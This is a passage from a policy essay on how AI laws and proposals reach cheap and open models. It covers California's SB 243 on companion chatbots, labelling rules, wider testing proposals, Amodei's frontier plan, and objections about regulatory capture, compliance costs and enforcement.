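California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, applies regardless of a model's size. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines roughly as systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Anyone who offers one to Californians must have a procedure to keep it from encouraging suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images.

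The same safeguards apply whether the chatbot runs on Astra, on Luna or on a free model in the operator's own office. The law puts the duty on the company that knows what the product is for. It should cover many AI toys, but it exempts simple voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship, and some toymakers may try to use that exemption. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

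Labelling rules also apply to the product. The EU Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated, and open-source systems are not exempt. China has required visible and hidden labels since September 2025. California's law applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users, so it may not cover a niche product.

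An amendment to the California law extends it to sites that offer generative AI systems for download. From January 2027, these sites must not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required hidden marks. Few other AI laws have tried to put a duty on distributors of open models. The amendment won't stop someone from removing the marking code after downloading a model.

Use-based rules can't do much to stop people from using AI to make weapons. The state can fine the operator of a companion app, but someone who asks a private copy of a model about viruses is both operator and user, so there is no separate operator to fine.

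### Proposals that could reach further

In November 2026 California published recommendations that would apply more widely than SB 53. They propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. The recommendations came from an order Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

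If legislators took "all AI companies" literally, cheap and open models would be included for the first time. The standard would be unworkable if it required the same evidence from a student project as from a flagship model, and it would add little if any model could meet it. The shutdown power would work on hosted models but not on copies of an open model on private computers.

Newsom has signed two laws that could supply the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence. A small developer could hire one of these organizations instead of building its own testing team, if the price were low enough.

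For open models, tests before release matter most. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a developer may release a model more openly after showing that it is safe enough. They point out that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, so a single rule for every "open-weight model" would make little sense. A law could require developers to test for the worst harm an altered copy could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

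A law could also require companies that host open models for customers to add classifiers to the most dangerous ones. China's rules already impose content duties on such hosts when they serve the Chinese public. A Western version would need to exempt organizations that run a model only for their own staff, such as a hospital. It would also need to apply to every large host at once, since customers can easily switch hosts. A simpler rule could require app makers to tell the model's developer who their product is for, and require developers to ask.

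Governments can set conditions on the AI models they buy without a new regulatory law. A US executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy language models only if they meet its standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Contracts could similarly require all of a supplier's models, including the cheapest, to resist known jailbreaks.

### Plans for the frontier laboratories

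The most prominent plans in late 2026 deal mainly with the strongest models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, suggests five elements for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and measures to pace the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI building more capable AI without human direction. He opposes a general pause.

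The risk assessments are the element most likely to reach cheap products, because Amodei describes them as applying to "commercially released models". That phrase covers cheaper tiers but may not cover free downloads, so whether a large part of the market was included would depend on its definition.

An earlier Anthropic draft, which Politico obtained, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Because this threshold is based on harm, it could in principle cover a cheap model as easily as an expensive one. But it would exclude nearly all the smaller harms that cheap models already contribute to, including bad advice from a toy and most of the frauds that Puri modelled.

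Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although Stanton (2026) says in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may resist any bill. Representative Lori Trahan has released an updated FRONTIER Act that would set a federal floor for AI legislation, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. A floor would let states add stricter rules, which matters because the US rules on companion chatbots and labels come from state law.

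### Objections

Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, opposed a proposal to license the most capable models for this reason. He argued that established companies would try to capture the licensing board, because it would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, and that newcomers would need permission to compete. He also feared that only a few companies would have full access to powerful models while everyone else used restricted versions.

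Compliance costs burden small companies most. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because it requires no license and puts its heaviest duties on companies with high revenue. The wider proposals are more likely to have it. Lawmakers could reduce the burden by accepting free classifiers and paying for the tests, but if they exempted small hosts entirely, attackers would know which hosts to use.

SB 53's revenue threshold may exempt Z.ai from the law's heaviest duties in 2026, the year it released GLM-5.3. Z.ai had revenue of about 312 million yuan, or $43 million, in 2024, according to its stock-market prospectus. Its revenue would have needed to grow more than elevenfold in 2025 for those duties to apply.

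Rules could also damage open research. Howard argues that many more experts can find and fix dangers if they can study the models directly. Özcan and colleagues, who favor restrictions on the riskiest releases, accept that open models have considerable benefits. They cite nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software site GitHub in 2024, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. These benefits are a good reason to exempt small and weak models, but a weaker reason to publish a model that could help with biological weapons, since a developer can give outside researchers access to the weights without publishing them.

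The law is harder to enforce against developers abroad. The EU Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European staff, assets or customers. It could put pressure on European hosts and download sites instead. License terms are no substitute for enforcement. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open models were used in Chinese military projects even though the license forbade it.

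A law also can't do much about copies already in circulation, because weights are only numbers that anyone can copy. But rules on release can still affect the next model, because the best open models still come from companies that a government can identify. Howard thought that controlling the spread of models was hopeless, both because weights are so easy to copy and because volunteers could pool their home computers to train new models. However, pooled home computers haven't produced a model near the frontier.

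Howard proposed regulating how people use AI and protecting the places where misuse does its damage. Howard's example was the benchtop DNA printer, a machine that could help someone make a pathogen. If manufacturers had to check what their machines were asked to print, the check would work whether the customer used a flagship model, a cheaper tier or a private copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. It would not help against cyberattacks or fraud, which don't require a DNA printer.
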